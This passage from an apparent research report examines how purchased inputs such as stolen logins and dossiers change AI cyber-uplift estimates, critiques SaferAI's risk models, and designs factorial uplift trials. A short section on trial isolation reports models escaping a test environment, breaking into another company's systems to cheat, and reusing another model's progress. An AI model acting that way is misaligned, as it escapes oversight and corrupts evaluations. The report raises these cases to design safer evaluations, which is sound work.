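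In case B of the worked examples, a new model raised the success rate of an attacker with a bought password from 8% to 24%. Suppose a free model would already raise it to 20%. The new model then adds 4 percentage points, not 16. The effect of AI as a whole is still 16 points, but 12 of them would remain if the developer never released the new model.

The next-best model has to be one the attacker can use for the task. Before 2026, forum members who turned to open-weight models found them slow, demanding on hardware and much less useful than the leading chatbots. But TU Berlin's phishing system ran on small open models for a few cents per email. A new model may therefore add little over a free one for ordinary phishing, but much more for finding a way through a company's network.

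Anthropic's biology cases show that a user's alternatives matter in another field too, though the company doesn't claim that the scientists involved intended harm. One platform for virologists used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so its customers lost only the difference in quality between the two models. In another case, safeguards restricted a bird flu researcher to some of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged to have given limited help. A refusal can therefore prevent a lot of uplift or almost none, depending on what the user turns to instead.

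The prices criminals pay could help measure this gap. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of services that sell output the main chatbots won't provide. In 2023, one seller charged $1 for a fake nude image. Few people would keep paying if a free model could easily do the same job, so a falling price might mean that safeguards no longer made much difference. It could also mean that more sellers had entered the market.

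Comparing a model with the next-best one can mislead when several companies do it at once. Suppose no free model exists and two companies are about to release equally capable models. Each could correctly report that its own release adds nothing, since attackers would otherwise use its competitor's. But if neither released its model, the attackers in case B would succeed 8% of the time instead of 24%. The comparison suits a company that can't influence what others do, but a government that can restrict both models needs to consider them together.

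### Effects on the market for stolen data

So far, the calculations in this section have taken the price of stolen data as given. But models could change it in at least three ways:

| Effect of AI models | Price of stolen data | Amount sold |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves can collect data more cheaply | Falls | Rises |
| Buyers can make more money from the data | Rises | Rises |
| Buyers use models instead of the data | Falls | Falls |

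Rising sales could therefore mean that models and stolen data are complements, or just that data has become cheaper to steal. The rough test suggested earlier used only sales, but it should also include prices. All three effects could also happen at once and partly cancel each other out.

There is some evidence that AI reduces the work needed to steal logins. EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes an attack from the second quarter of 2026 in which someone used an AI coding chatbot to steal thousands of logins. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) adds that people were barely involved. But one such attack would add little to the supply. Even 5,000 logins would only match the contents of about a hundred typical infostealer logs, and a single market listed about 30,000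 logs a month in early 2025. Attackers may also keep what they steal instead of selling it, as the member of the extortion collective who searched Android apps seems to have done with many of the logins.

Models could make data more valuable mainly by reading it. Suppose someone offers a company's stolen email archive for $300. A fraudster expects to make $800 from the unpaid invoices in it, but finding them by hand would take 100 hours, or $1,000 of time at $10 an hour, so the archive isn't worth buying. If a model could find the invoices for $20, the fraudster could pay up to $780 for the archive without losing money. These figures are invented, but Rapid7 expects the same kind of change because models can search large collections of stolen documents for material that criminals can sell or use for extortion.

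Sellers of stolen data may already be using AI to sort it. Sophos describes a platform for stolen corporate data, launched in March 2026, whose operators say they use machine learning to remove junk and organize the rest so that customers can buy only the part they want. If this works, a fraudster could buy just a company's invoices, and sellers could make money from archives that nobody would have read before. Sophos hasn't validated the operators' claims, and the announcement doesn't show that anyone is buying.

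Most of the evidence that models are replacing purchases concerns hired labour. Sophos found forum members worrying that AI would leave less work for people who write malware and scripts. Collecting public facts with a model is cheap, which gives people who buy dossiers a reason to switch, but the phishing studies didn't measure whether they did.

Prices don't settle the question, because the earlier figures for infostealer logs come from different markets, and Hughes and colleagues didn't track stolen data prices. Dupont proposes monitoring the share of criminal products that sellers advertise as using AI. This would be easier to measure, but he points out that it wouldn't show adoption.

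A better test would repeat Campobasso and Allodi's 2021 study, which recorded the prices of infostealer logs and which ones sold. Their data predate ChatGPT, which makes them a useful baseline. Researchers would have to find a comparable market and allow for police seizures and changes in login security since then. They could also check whether buyers now favour different logs. In the 2021 study, the number and kind of logins in a log had little effect on whether it sold. If buyers now use models to search logs for valuable accounts, logs with more of those accounts should sell faster.

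## Purchased inputs in quantitative risk models

Quantitative risk models use explicit numbers to combine evidence about prices, success rates and attackers' habits into an estimate of the total harm from an AI model. Their builders must decide how attackers get each input, including whether they buy it. In December 2025, SaferAI published one of the first systematic attempts to model the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks this way, and one of its scenarios starts with bought passwords.

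### How SaferAI's models work

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, each for a different type of attack:

- OC1: phishing followed by invoice fraud.
- OC2: data theft with purchased credentials, and phishing by brokers who sell credentials.
- OC3: flooding a company's systems with traffic, ransomware against a smaller company, and ransomware against a large one.
- OC4: sabotage of a smaller electricity network and of a larger one.
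- OC5: espionage against a weapons manufacturer.

The nine scenarios were chosen for being realistic, historically common and likely to involve some uplift from AI. Because of the last criterion, they aren't a fair sample of cybercrime, so finding that AI raises the risk in most of them is only weak evidence about other attacks.

Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The researchers first estimated baseline values for these quantities, assuming AI gives attackers negligible help. They used incident reports, official statistics and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.

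The researchers then linked the quantities to two AI benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench tests whether an AI can find, exploit or fix real software flaws. For each quantity, estimators considered a series of increasingly hard benchmark tasks and answered questions such as how likely an attacker would be to get into the network with an AI that could solve that task but none harder. The researchers could then use an AI's benchmark scores to estimate the risk it creates.

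Nine human experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five security specialists and asked it to answer as each one. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Each estimate has a best guess and a range. The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. They drew a random value for each quantity, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times to get a spread of possible yearly damage. Each draw used only one expert's estimates, which kept a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates together.

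The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. One was the best AI of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and the top system on BountyBench found 12.5% of the flaws. The other, which they call the saturated level, was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

### Success and volume in three scenarios

Murray and colleagues separate two ways in which AI can increase harm:

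efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without it

volume uplift = yearly attempts by all attackers with AI ÷ yearly attempts by all attackers without it

If the damage per success stays the same, total harm is roughly proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. Doubling either one therefore roughly doubles the harm.

Three of the scenarios involve inputs that attackers often buy or sell. The results below are for the AI of October 2025:

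| | OC1 phishing | OC2 data theft | OC2 access brokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker starts | Researches the target from public sources, then phishes | Buys credentials | Phishes companies and infects computers with an infostealer |
| How the attacker makes money | Redirects an invoice payment | Threatens to publish stolen data | Sells credentials to other criminals |
| Chance of success | Rose | Did not rise | Rose |
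| Number of attempts | Among the two largest increases | Among the two largest increases | Smaller change |
| Total expected harm | Largest proportional increase of all nine | Rose | Rose |

The simulated experts attributed the large increase in phishing mainly to the possibility that AI could help write personalised emails and could collect and process information about the targets. An attacker who already buys dossiers would gain less from AI's help with gathering information, so the estimate probably overstates uplift for that attacker. But the scenario's attacker has at most $1,000 for the whole operation and might not afford a bulk order of personal data, so research from public sources may be a reasonable baseline for many amateurs.

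The data-theft result fits the idea that a purchase can substitute for a model's help. Across the nine scenarios, getting into the network was one of the steps where AI tended to help most, though the pattern varied a lot. Someone who buys a working login has already done much of that step, so the AI of 2025 may have had little left to improve.

AI still increased the number of data thefts that criminals attempted. An uplift trial that gave everyone a stolen login and counted successful break-ins could miss this increase. Attempts per attacker were not the largest contributor to the change in risk in any scenario, so new attackers may account for much of the increase.

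### Why the comparison is weak evidence

The phishing and data-theft scenarios differ in much more than the purchase of a login. In the phishing scenario, a lone amateur redirects invoices from smaller companies and regional banks. The data-theft scenario involves up to three people with about $10,000 who steal data from organisations such as law firms and healthcare providers. After buying a login, they still have to find and copy the data and persuade the victim to pay. Any of these differences could explain why AI raised the success rate in one scenario and not the other.

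A fairer test would keep everything else the same. Murray and colleagues already do something similar for target size, with the same kind of ransomware group attacking a smaller company in one scenario and a large one in another. They could pair the existing data-theft scenario with one in which the same group phishes for its credentials.

The benchmarks are also a poor guide to phishing because neither measures social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain information or access. A simulated expert therefore had to use an AI's skill at finding software flaws or solving hacking puzzles to estimate how well it would deceive an employee. The estimate may depend more on what Claude learned about phishing in training than on the benchmark score.

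Another problem is that the simulated experts sometimes made AI look harmful to the attacker just by giving ranges that were too narrow. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the researchers calculate the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate for the number of attempts has a most likely value of 40 and a range of 10 to 400, which gives an average of 95. A simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 50 to account for AI and gives a range of 30 to 80, which lowers the average to about 52. The most likely value has risen by a quarter, but the average used in the risk calculation has fallen by almost half because the new range leaves out the high values.

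Murray and colleagues say this problem contributed to the apparent declines in several scenarios, including data theft. They fit a different curve for probabilities, but a narrower range can lower the average in the same way. The simulated experts also generally saw little benefit from AI in these cases, or thought it might hinder the attacker. The lack of uplift in the success rate could therefore be partly real and partly an artefact of the ranges, so it is not a reliable measurement of how bought passwords change uplift.

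The volume result has a different weakness, because it relies on simulated experts' estimates of quantities. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Nobody has made the same comparison for data theft. If the simulated estimates are also too low there, the real increase in attempts could be larger than the risk model suggests.

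Some real-world data also raise doubts about the large increase in phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no sign of a surge in reported phishing after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. An industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a provider of free domain names. If so, losing one free input had a bigger visible effect than gaining a tool that writes emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing may not have been the bottleneck, though they accept that criminals might have been slow to adopt AI. Their figures also predate the AI in SaferAI's comparison.

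The saturated level may now be a better guide than the 2025 level to what AI can do for attackers, because by April 2026 an AI agent could solve hacking challenges that nearly everyone in the RAND trial had failed to solve. In SaferAI's results, the success rate for data theft is higher at the saturated level than with the AI of 2025, and phishing and data theft still have the largest increases in volume. So even if AI did not raise the success rate of attackers with a bought login in 2025, it may do so now.

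Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the results can still help with relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. That seems reasonable when a difference is large and has a clear explanation, but the effect of buying credentials doesn't yet meet that standard.

### Where purchases already enter the calculation

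Bought inputs affect several of SaferAI's estimates, though its risk models don't include a decision about whether to buy. In some scenarios, SaferAI sets the chance of success for research and preparation at 100%. An attacker who fails at this stage never begins an attack, so SaferAI accounts for these failures by lowering the number of attempts instead.

Counting attempts this way makes sense for purchases too, but their effects then appear in the number of attempts instead of the success rate. Suppose an attacker buys ten passwords and only two work. If an attempt begins with a working password, the eight failures don't lower the success rate. They use up money and time, so the attacker makes fewer attempts. If a model helps the attacker find working passwords more cheaply, the number of attempts rises and the success rate stays the same. The data-theft result could partly reflect this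 way of counting.

The ransomware baseline shows how the researchers account for attackers' time. They consider a group of ten people, six of whom carry out attacks. Half the attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. An average attempt therefore takes 4.25 days of one person's time, which they round to five. Six people could make about six attempts a week, but the researchers halve this to allow for poor coordination, which gives about 150 a year. After considering historical data, they choose 200 attempts a year as the most likely number, with a range from 75 to 500.

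They also looked at what the group might buy. An exploit could cost $10,000 to $50,000, but free ones are widely available. Renting a tool that disguises malware costs $50 to $250 a month. They concluded that these costs don't limit the number of attacks. That is probably right for a group with $1 million, but it would be wrong for an amateur with $1,000. For the group, a purchase matters mainly if it saves days of work.

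The number of attackers in the scenario depends on how groups enter a network. The researchers started with an estimated 32 suitable ransomware groups and assumed that 29% of them exploit software flaws to get in, which left about ten. Other groups use different methods, including stolen credentials. A change of method can therefore look like an increase in crime. Suppose AI makes exploits so easy that five groups stop buying credentials and use exploits instead. The number of attackers rises from about ten to 15, but there are still only 32 groups. If the five groups are no more active or successful than before, total harm hasn't changed.

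The simulated experts disagreed about where extra attackers would come from. Some expected existing groups to switch methods, while others expected weaker groups or newcomers. The human experts pointed out that becoming a partner of an established ransomware operation can be harder than the technical work. One operation, for example, required a one-bitcoin deposit. AI doesn't remove that cost, so easier hacking might bring in fewer newcomers than one would expect.

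### Adding a choice between making and buying

SaferAI's method can already represent alternatives. In a companion paper, Murray and colleagues describe a "CHOICE" gate for steps where an attacker can use any of several methods but only one at a time. Their example is an attacker who can smuggle data out through a hidden internet connection or on an insider's USB stick, but can't risk trying both. The gate could also represent a choice between phishing for a password and buying one.

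To include purchases, the risk model would need a rule for which method the attacker picks. The simplest rule, used in the earlier cost calculations, is that the attacker gets a working input in whichever way costs least. The cost of buying would be the real cost, including the cost of entering the market and the risk of arrest, though the example below leaves those two out. Price and reliability would each have a range, like the other quantities in the model.

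Suppose a small group of data thieves has $6,000 a year to spend on logins, and each attempt at data theft starts with one working login. A working login costs them $400 if they phish by hand and $150 if they phish with a model. They could also buy logins, but the analyst doesn't know exactly what a working one would cost that way. Each purchase costs either $50 or $100, including handling, and either 50% or 10% of purchases work. All four combinations are equally likely. These figures are invented.

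| Cost of each purchase | Share that work | Real cost of a working login | Attempts per year without the model | Attempts per year with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | $100 | 60, by buying | 60, by buying |
| $50 | 10% | $500 | 15, by hand | 40, with the model |
| $100 | 50% | $200 | 30, by buying | 40, with the model |
| $100 | 10% | $1,000 | 15, by hand | 40, with the model |
| Average | | | 30 | 45 |

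If the analyst ignored purchases, the AI model would seem to raise the number of attempts from 15 to 40, a factor of 2.7. With purchases included, it raises the average from 30 to 45, a factor of 1.5. The usual comparison ignores purchases and overstates the increase, because the group would have bought its logins anyway in half the cases.

The same calculation can also show that a purchase increases uplift. Suppose the AI model doesn't help with phishing but raises the chance of success after login from 10% to 12%. Without purchases, the group makes 15 attempts a year, so the AI model adds 0.3 successful thefts. With purchases, the group makes 30 attempts on average, and the AI model adds 0.6. A risk model that includes the choice to purchase can therefore correct both overestimates and underestimates of uplift, and the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the purchase is a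 substitute or a complement.

The simulation needs to make the choice separately in each draw, because averages leave out the cases where buying is very cheap and the model adds nothing. If the analyst used the average purchase cost of $75 and the average success rate of 30%, the real cost of a bought login would be $250. The group would then make 24 attempts without the model and 40 with it, which is 1.7 times as many instead of 1.5.

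### Uncertain prices and different attackers

The analyst also has to decide whether a range describes uncertainty about an average or differences between individual attackers. SaferAI's ranges describe experts' uncertainty about an average. In the example, a 50% chance that purchases are unreliable could mean that the analyst doesn't know whether the market is reliable. The true uplift could then be anywhere from nothing to 2.7 times. But it could also mean that half the groups buy from reliable sellers and half from unreliable ones. The population's average uplift is then either 1.3 or 1.8 times, depending on the price, which the analyst still doesn't know.

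Real prices involve both uncertainty and variation. Analysts don't know exactly how reliable sellers are, and established criminals can find better sellers than newcomers can. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that separates uncertainty from variation, but they left it out for simplicity. It seems worth the extra work for purchases. Alternatively, analysts could run the risk model once for newcomers and once for established criminals.

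Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, warn about adding too much detail. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that more complex risk models are worthwhile when the data are poor. One reason is that any two quantities may be related, so each added quantity creates more pairs to consider. Ten quantities make 45 pairs, and adding a price and a reliability would bring the total to 66. Most current risk models assume that the quantities are independent, though they often aren't.

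If the cheap logins in the example were always the unreliable ones, the model would increase attempts by a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.5. An analyst who took accurate figures for price and reliability from market surveys but ignored the connection between them would still get the wrong answer.

Jackson and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when one quantity changes. In the example, learning the price would move the estimated uplift to 1.3 or 1.8 times, while learning the reliability would move it to 1.1 or 2.7 times. Reliability matters more partly because the example gives it a wider range. That may be realistic, because researchers have recorded thousands of asking prices but have much less evidence about how often purchases work. A few good tests of reliability might therefore improve a risk model more than additional price surveys would.

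If a sensitivity analysis shows that buying inputs hardly ever changes the result, the analyst can leave that option out of the model. A model of a state group that can break in by itself probably doesn't need a detailed market for passwords. For small criminal groups, including the option seems worth the small added complexity, because it avoids a comparison with attackers who never buy anything.

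### Linking sellers, buyers and prices

SaferAI treats access brokers and data thieves separately, although one group produces what the other buys. In the broker scenario, most of the harm occurs after someone else uses the stolen credentials. Murray and colleagues estimated this later harm fairly roughly and counted only credentials that led to ransomware. They suggest linking risk models so that the output of one becomes an input to another.

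A model that links the supply of stolen logins to attacks would need to account for demand. On the market that Campobasso and Allodi studied, most infostealer logs went unsold. If buyers already have more logins than they can use and AI doubles the supply, the increase might mostly add to the unsold stock, though it could still do harm by lowering prices or giving buyers a better choice of victims. An analyst who assumes that the same share of logins leads to attacks would double the estimated harm, which could overstate it.

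Prices also create a loop that SaferAI's current model structure can't represent. AI can change how many logins attackers buy, which changes the price, which changes how many they buy. The risk models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each quantity depends on earlier ones, and a standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop. Jackson and colleagues discuss alternatives, including simulations of many individual attackers who react to one another. They also list influence diagrams, which add decisions to a Bayesian network and would suit the choice between making and buying an input. A simpler option is to keep prices fixed and update them often.

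Updating prices has a drawback, because recent prices may already reflect criminals' use of AI. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks that didn't involve AI to become harder to find, so that researchers may eventually have to run uplift studies to get a baseline. SaferAI avoided some of this problem by using data mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI, but that data is becoming less accurate for today's markets. An analyst could run the risk model with both old and new prices. If the same safeguard prevents the most harm in both versions, the choice of prices may not matter much for choosing a safeguard, even if the damage estimates differ.

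A risk model that includes purchases would also yield testable predictions. In the example, counting failed purchases, attackers make 180 purchases in total across the four equally likely cases without the AI model and 120 with it. If attackers behaved this way, the spread of capable AI models should cut sales of logins by about a third. If sales stayed the same while phishing became much cheaper, the analyst would have reason to doubt the rule that attackers pick the cheapest option.

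## Designing an uplift study in which participants can buy

A risk model that allows for purchases needs estimates of how often attackers succeed with an AI model alone, with a purchase alone, with both and with neither. None of the uplift trials described so far measured all four rates. A trial could do so by randomly assigning participants to four equal groups, which would receive an AI model, a budget, both or neither. Participants with a budget would spend it in a simulated shop stocked with invented goods, so no money would go to criminals.

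### The comparisons and the budget

This is a factorial trial, like the medical ones mentioned earlier. In *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, Kahan, Hall and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to state which groups they will compare, because the same trial can answer different questions. This trial could measure the uplift over the no-model baseline, the uplift over the market baseline, or the average of the two.

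The average has the drawback of mixing buyers with non-buyers. Kahan and colleagues also advise against first checking whether two treatments interact and then choosing a comparison, since this can bias the result. A developer who chose the baseline after seeing the results could also pick whichever one made its model look safer.

Participants' budget should match that of the attacker under study. Zhang sorts attackers into five financial tiers, based partly on records of what terrorists and criminals have spent. The lowest tier is below $1,000 and the next goes up to $50,000. A trial can imitate a budget of a few hundred dollars fairly well, but not one of $1 million, which a group might spend on months of skilled work. This design therefore suits studies of amateurs and small groups best.

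Attackers can also spend money on the model. Zhang cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that AI succeeds at more hacking tasks when it can use more computation. If only participants with a budget could buy extra computation, researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of stolen data. They can avoid this by giving everyone who has the model the same computation allowance.

### Existing simulated markets

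Police trainers have already built a simulated criminal market. In 2015, INTERPOL ran a five-day course on a private network with its own currency. Officers played buyers, sellers and administrators, and practised shutting the market down. According to the International Business Times, INTERPOL copied the listings and prices from a real drug market that had disappeared.

In *From Dockets to Docker*, Tippe, Spiekermann and Tippe (2026) used court records from 16 cases to build a similar market for training investigators. Four police specialists then spent three hours investigating the market and judged how realistic it was. An uplift study could ask fraud investigators to judge its shop in the same way.

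Tippe and colleagues also noticed that the market's well-protected website seemed to make the specialists overestimate its operators' competence in other areas. Four people are too few to establish this, but if a study's simulated shop looks too professional, participants might trust its sellers more than they would trust real ones.

### An account-takeover exercise

Suppose researchers want to study an amateur who can spend up to $1,000 on a whole operation. They invent ten companies, each with a website and a fictitious employee who pays the bills, and put them on a closed practice network. Participants have two days to get into any one of the ten employees' mailboxes and find an invoice the researchers planted there.

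The researchers recruit 400 adults with little hacking experience. They could form sets of four similar people and randomly assign one person from each set to each group. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of security testing with 40 participants, paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one of each pair an AI model.

Participants with a budget get $300 in play money, on the assumption that the attacker's other costs use up the rest. The shop sells:

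| Item | Price | Delivery | Failures | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dossier on one employee | $5 | 30 minutes | One in five describes the wrong person | Assumed, as the available prices are mostly for bulk orders |
| Login for one of the companies | $10 | 30 minutes | Seven in eight don't work | Typical price of an infostealer log in early 2025; Li and colleagues' match rate for keylogger passwords |
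| Hired break-in to one mailbox | $383 | One day | Eight in nine services never get in, usually without charging | Mirian and colleagues' 2019 study |

The hired break-in is too expensive for these participants, but a trial of better-funded criminals could use the same shop with a larger budget. The shop stocks only six logins, because attackers can't count on finding one for their chosen company. Someone who buys all six for $60 has about a 55% chance of getting at least one that works.

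The researchers pay participants 10 cents in real money for each play dollar left unspent, so that they have a reason to save. Participants who succeed also get $100. Participants without a budget get a flat $30 and the same $100 prize for success, so that everyone starts with the same amount to gain.

The study needs people to receive the phishing messages, so paid volunteers play the employees. Each volunteer gets a description of the employee's job and an inbox of ordinary mail, and doesn't know which group a message comes from. The volunteers know some messages will be fake, which probably makes them more suspicious than real employees. Their suspicion affects the results of all four groups, but it could still shrink the differences between them.

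The practice network also needs an automatic defender that locks accounts after suspicious logins. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests of hacking ability now need active defenders because AI agents can solve so many undefended challenges. They also saw one model save time by using progress another model had left on the same system, so each participant should get a fresh copy of the network.

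The study also needs strong isolation. CSIS describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models escaped an isolated test, broke into another company's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat. A model might likewise find it easier to steal from the shop than to buy from it. The researchers should secure the shop and its records against the model and check afterwards how each participant got each item.

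Participants without the model may also cheat by using a chatbot of their own, especially with $100 at stake. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest restricted laptops, monitoring and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers should also use the same version of the model throughout, since one interviewee found that a model began refusing more requests after an update.

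### Reporting the results

The researchers record whether each participant succeeded, how long it took, how much they spent and which step they reached. The steps are choosing a target, learning about them, getting a working password, passing any second login check and finding the invoice. Suppose the success rates are as follows, with 95% confidence intervals for the absolute uplift:

| Invented results, 100 people per group | No budget | $300 budget |
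|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10% | 35% |
| With the model | 30% | 45% |
| Absolute uplift | 20 points (9 to 31) | 10 points (−4 to 24) |
| Relative uplift | 3 times | 1.3 times |

The trial hasn't shown that the budget changes the model's uplift. The interaction, which is the difference between the two absolute uplifts, is −10 points with an interval from −27 to 7. The interval for the budget groups includes zero and the other doesn't, but this isn't enough to conclude that the model helps only people who can't buy. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, simulated medical trials and found that 7% to 64% of them, depending on the trial's characteristics, had a significant effect in only one of two subgroups.

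The main comparison should include everyone who received a budget, whether or not they spent it. People who choose to buy may be more skilled or more determined than those who don't, so comparing only the buyers would undo the benefit of random assignment. The researchers can separately report the share of participants who bought something.

A full report would also give the price on which each shop item was based, the date of that price, the failure rates, the stock and the model's version. CSIS wants evaluators to state which human interventions and physical constraints remain. In this study, the researchers should state that nobody had to collect any money. Vaccaro and colleagues go further and ask for evidence that success at a harmless stand-in task predicts success at similar tasks. An exercise with invented companies would need such evidence before anyone used its success rates to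 predict real fraud.

### The number of participants

Detecting an interaction between AI access and a budget takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average uplift of the same size. Researchers calculate the average by adding the uplifts with and without a budget and halving the total, which also halves the margin of error. They calculate the interaction by subtracting one uplift from the other, with no halving, so its margin of error is twice that of the average. Halving a margin of error requires four times as many participants.

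With success rates like those in the table, a trial needs about 610 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average uplift of 10 percentage points, and about 2,430 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size. Brookes and colleagues found that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect had only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size.

Halving the size of an interaction quadruples the sample needed to detect it. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) bases its figure on an interaction half the size of the main effect. The sample sizes in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* follow the same rule, rising from 664 people for an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations to 10,624 for one of 0.15.

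Purchases may not follow this pattern, because they can greatly change a model's uplift. In case B of the worked examples, a bought password raised the uplift from 2 points to 16. Detecting an interaction that large would take only about 470 people. Researchers could run a small pilot to find out whether to expect one.

Vaccaro and colleagues want safety trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. That would raise the sample from 2,430 people to about 4,000. Recruiting that many would be hard but might be possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports inviting over 7,000 people and getting 527 usable "red teams", its term for those playing the attackers. But these were spread across four kinds of weapon and three groups, so an even split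 would put only about 44 in each group for each weapon.

### Cheaper designs

Many decisions don't require an estimate of the interaction. A developer who mainly worries about criminals with money could give all 400 participants a budget and half of them the model. With the success rates above, the interval for the uplift over the market baseline would be about 0 to 20 points, instead of −4 to 24. The trial wouldn't measure the model's effect on attackers who can't buy, so it suits a model for which that effect is already clear.

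Researchers could also give everyone a working login and test only the later steps. Banks do something similar when they hire hackers to test their defences. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) defines a "leg-up" as help for testers who can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative, for example because they lack time or resources. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) includes a process for leg-ups in the plan for each test. Researchers can use the same method to stop an early failure from hiding the model's effect on later steps.

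The result then needs adjusting for how often attackers would have a login. Suppose the model raises success after login from 50% to 65%, and 55% of buyers get a working login. The model's help after login would raise success across all buyers by about 8 percentage points. The model may add more by helping the other 45% get in by phishing, but this design can't measure that.

Testing each step separately uses participants more efficiently, since one person can attempt several short tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends this for biology, with separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Zhang suggests giving participants whatever the attacker would already know, so that they don't fail at something the attacker wouldn't need help with. For fraud, this could include facts from a bought dossier.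 The researchers would then have to combine the results in a risk model, whose estimate could be inaccurate if success at one step affects the next.

Using AI agents can reduce the number of human participants a study needs. Agents are cheap enough to run thousands of times, with and without a budget. Researchers would still need people for the two groups without a model. If the agent had the same success rates as people using the model, about 500 human participants could be enough to detect the 10-point interaction, instead of 2,430. But an agent may shop differently from a person, and its results show what the model can do alone rather than how much it helps someone.

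To estimate results at other prices without a new trial, the researchers can ask participants in advance for the most they would pay for each item. Experimental economists encourage honest answers by drawing a price at random and selling the item at that price if it is no higher than the participant's limit. Participants have a reason to state their true limit because they may miss a good deal if they understate it or pay more than the item is worth to them if they overstate it. The researchers could then use a risk model to estimate who would buy if prices changed.

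### Whether richer baselines excuse releases

Adding purchases to the baseline could help a developer argue that each new model adds little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open model adds minimal risk if it only copies capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. This seems right for a single release, provided attackers can get those capabilities. But a developer could stock the simulated shop with unrealistically cheap and reliable goods, which would raise the baseline and might make the model look harmless.

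Independent researchers should choose the shop's stock and prices before the trial begins. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register of study plans and review the methods before researchers collect any data. Zhang proposes a public register of the attackers that each evaluation covers. The shop's price list could go in either register.

When a purchase complements the model, as in case B, including it raises the measured absolute uplift, so a richer baseline doesn't always favour the developer.

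The risk that a study will excuse a release is greater when the baseline includes other AI models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that tested whether a new model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the report concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift". A comparison between two models can't support that conclusion, because both could help a great deal and still give similar results. The sample was also too small to rule out a large difference.

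The "boiling frog" problem mentioned earlier can also hide a breach of a safety limit. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's success rate by 3 percentage points. If the limit is 10 points above a fixed baseline, the fourth model would exceed it, at 12 points, but a developer who always compares with the previous model would report an increase of only 3.

An uplift estimate made when a model is released can also become too low later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that people can weaken an open model's safeguards by training it further, and recommends that developers retest after major changes to a model or its tools. From the start, a trial of an open-weight model should include a version without safeguards.

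### Fixed and updated baselines

A researcher can fix the shop's prices, stock and failure rates at their levels in a chosen year or update them for each trial. Suppose that attackers with a budget but no model succeed 30% of the time in a shop that represents 2021 and 35% of the time in today's shop. With the model, they succeed 45% of the time in today's shop.

The increase since 2021 is 15 points against the fixed baseline and 10 against the updated one, so the model accounts for 10 points and changes in the market for the other 5. AI may be partly responsible for those changes too, for example if sellers use it to steal data more cheaply. The total effect of AI is probably between 10 and 15 points, unless other changes, such as better login security, have hidden some of it.

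The fixed baseline is better for a limit on total risk, since the limit doesn't move as attackers improve, while the updated baseline is better for deciding whether restricting a particular model would prevent much harm now. A developer that justifies a release by saying the model adds little should report both, because a small increase matters more if the total is already close to the limit.

Saving an old price list isn't enough to keep a baseline fixed. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that even six months later, similar participants will perform differently because they have become more familiar with AI. Researchers also can't fairly compare people from an old trial with people from a new one, since they weren't randomly assigned between the two. Each new trial could include a small group that uses the old shop without a model. If this group's success rate has changed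 since the first trial, the researchers will know that the participants have changed.

### Fear, old prices and publication

The groups without a budget represent attackers who never buy anything. Analysts can combine the groups' results, weighting each by how common that type of attacker is, as in the earlier calculations. They can't estimate those shares from the trial, because buying in a simulated shop is much less frightening than dealing with a criminal.

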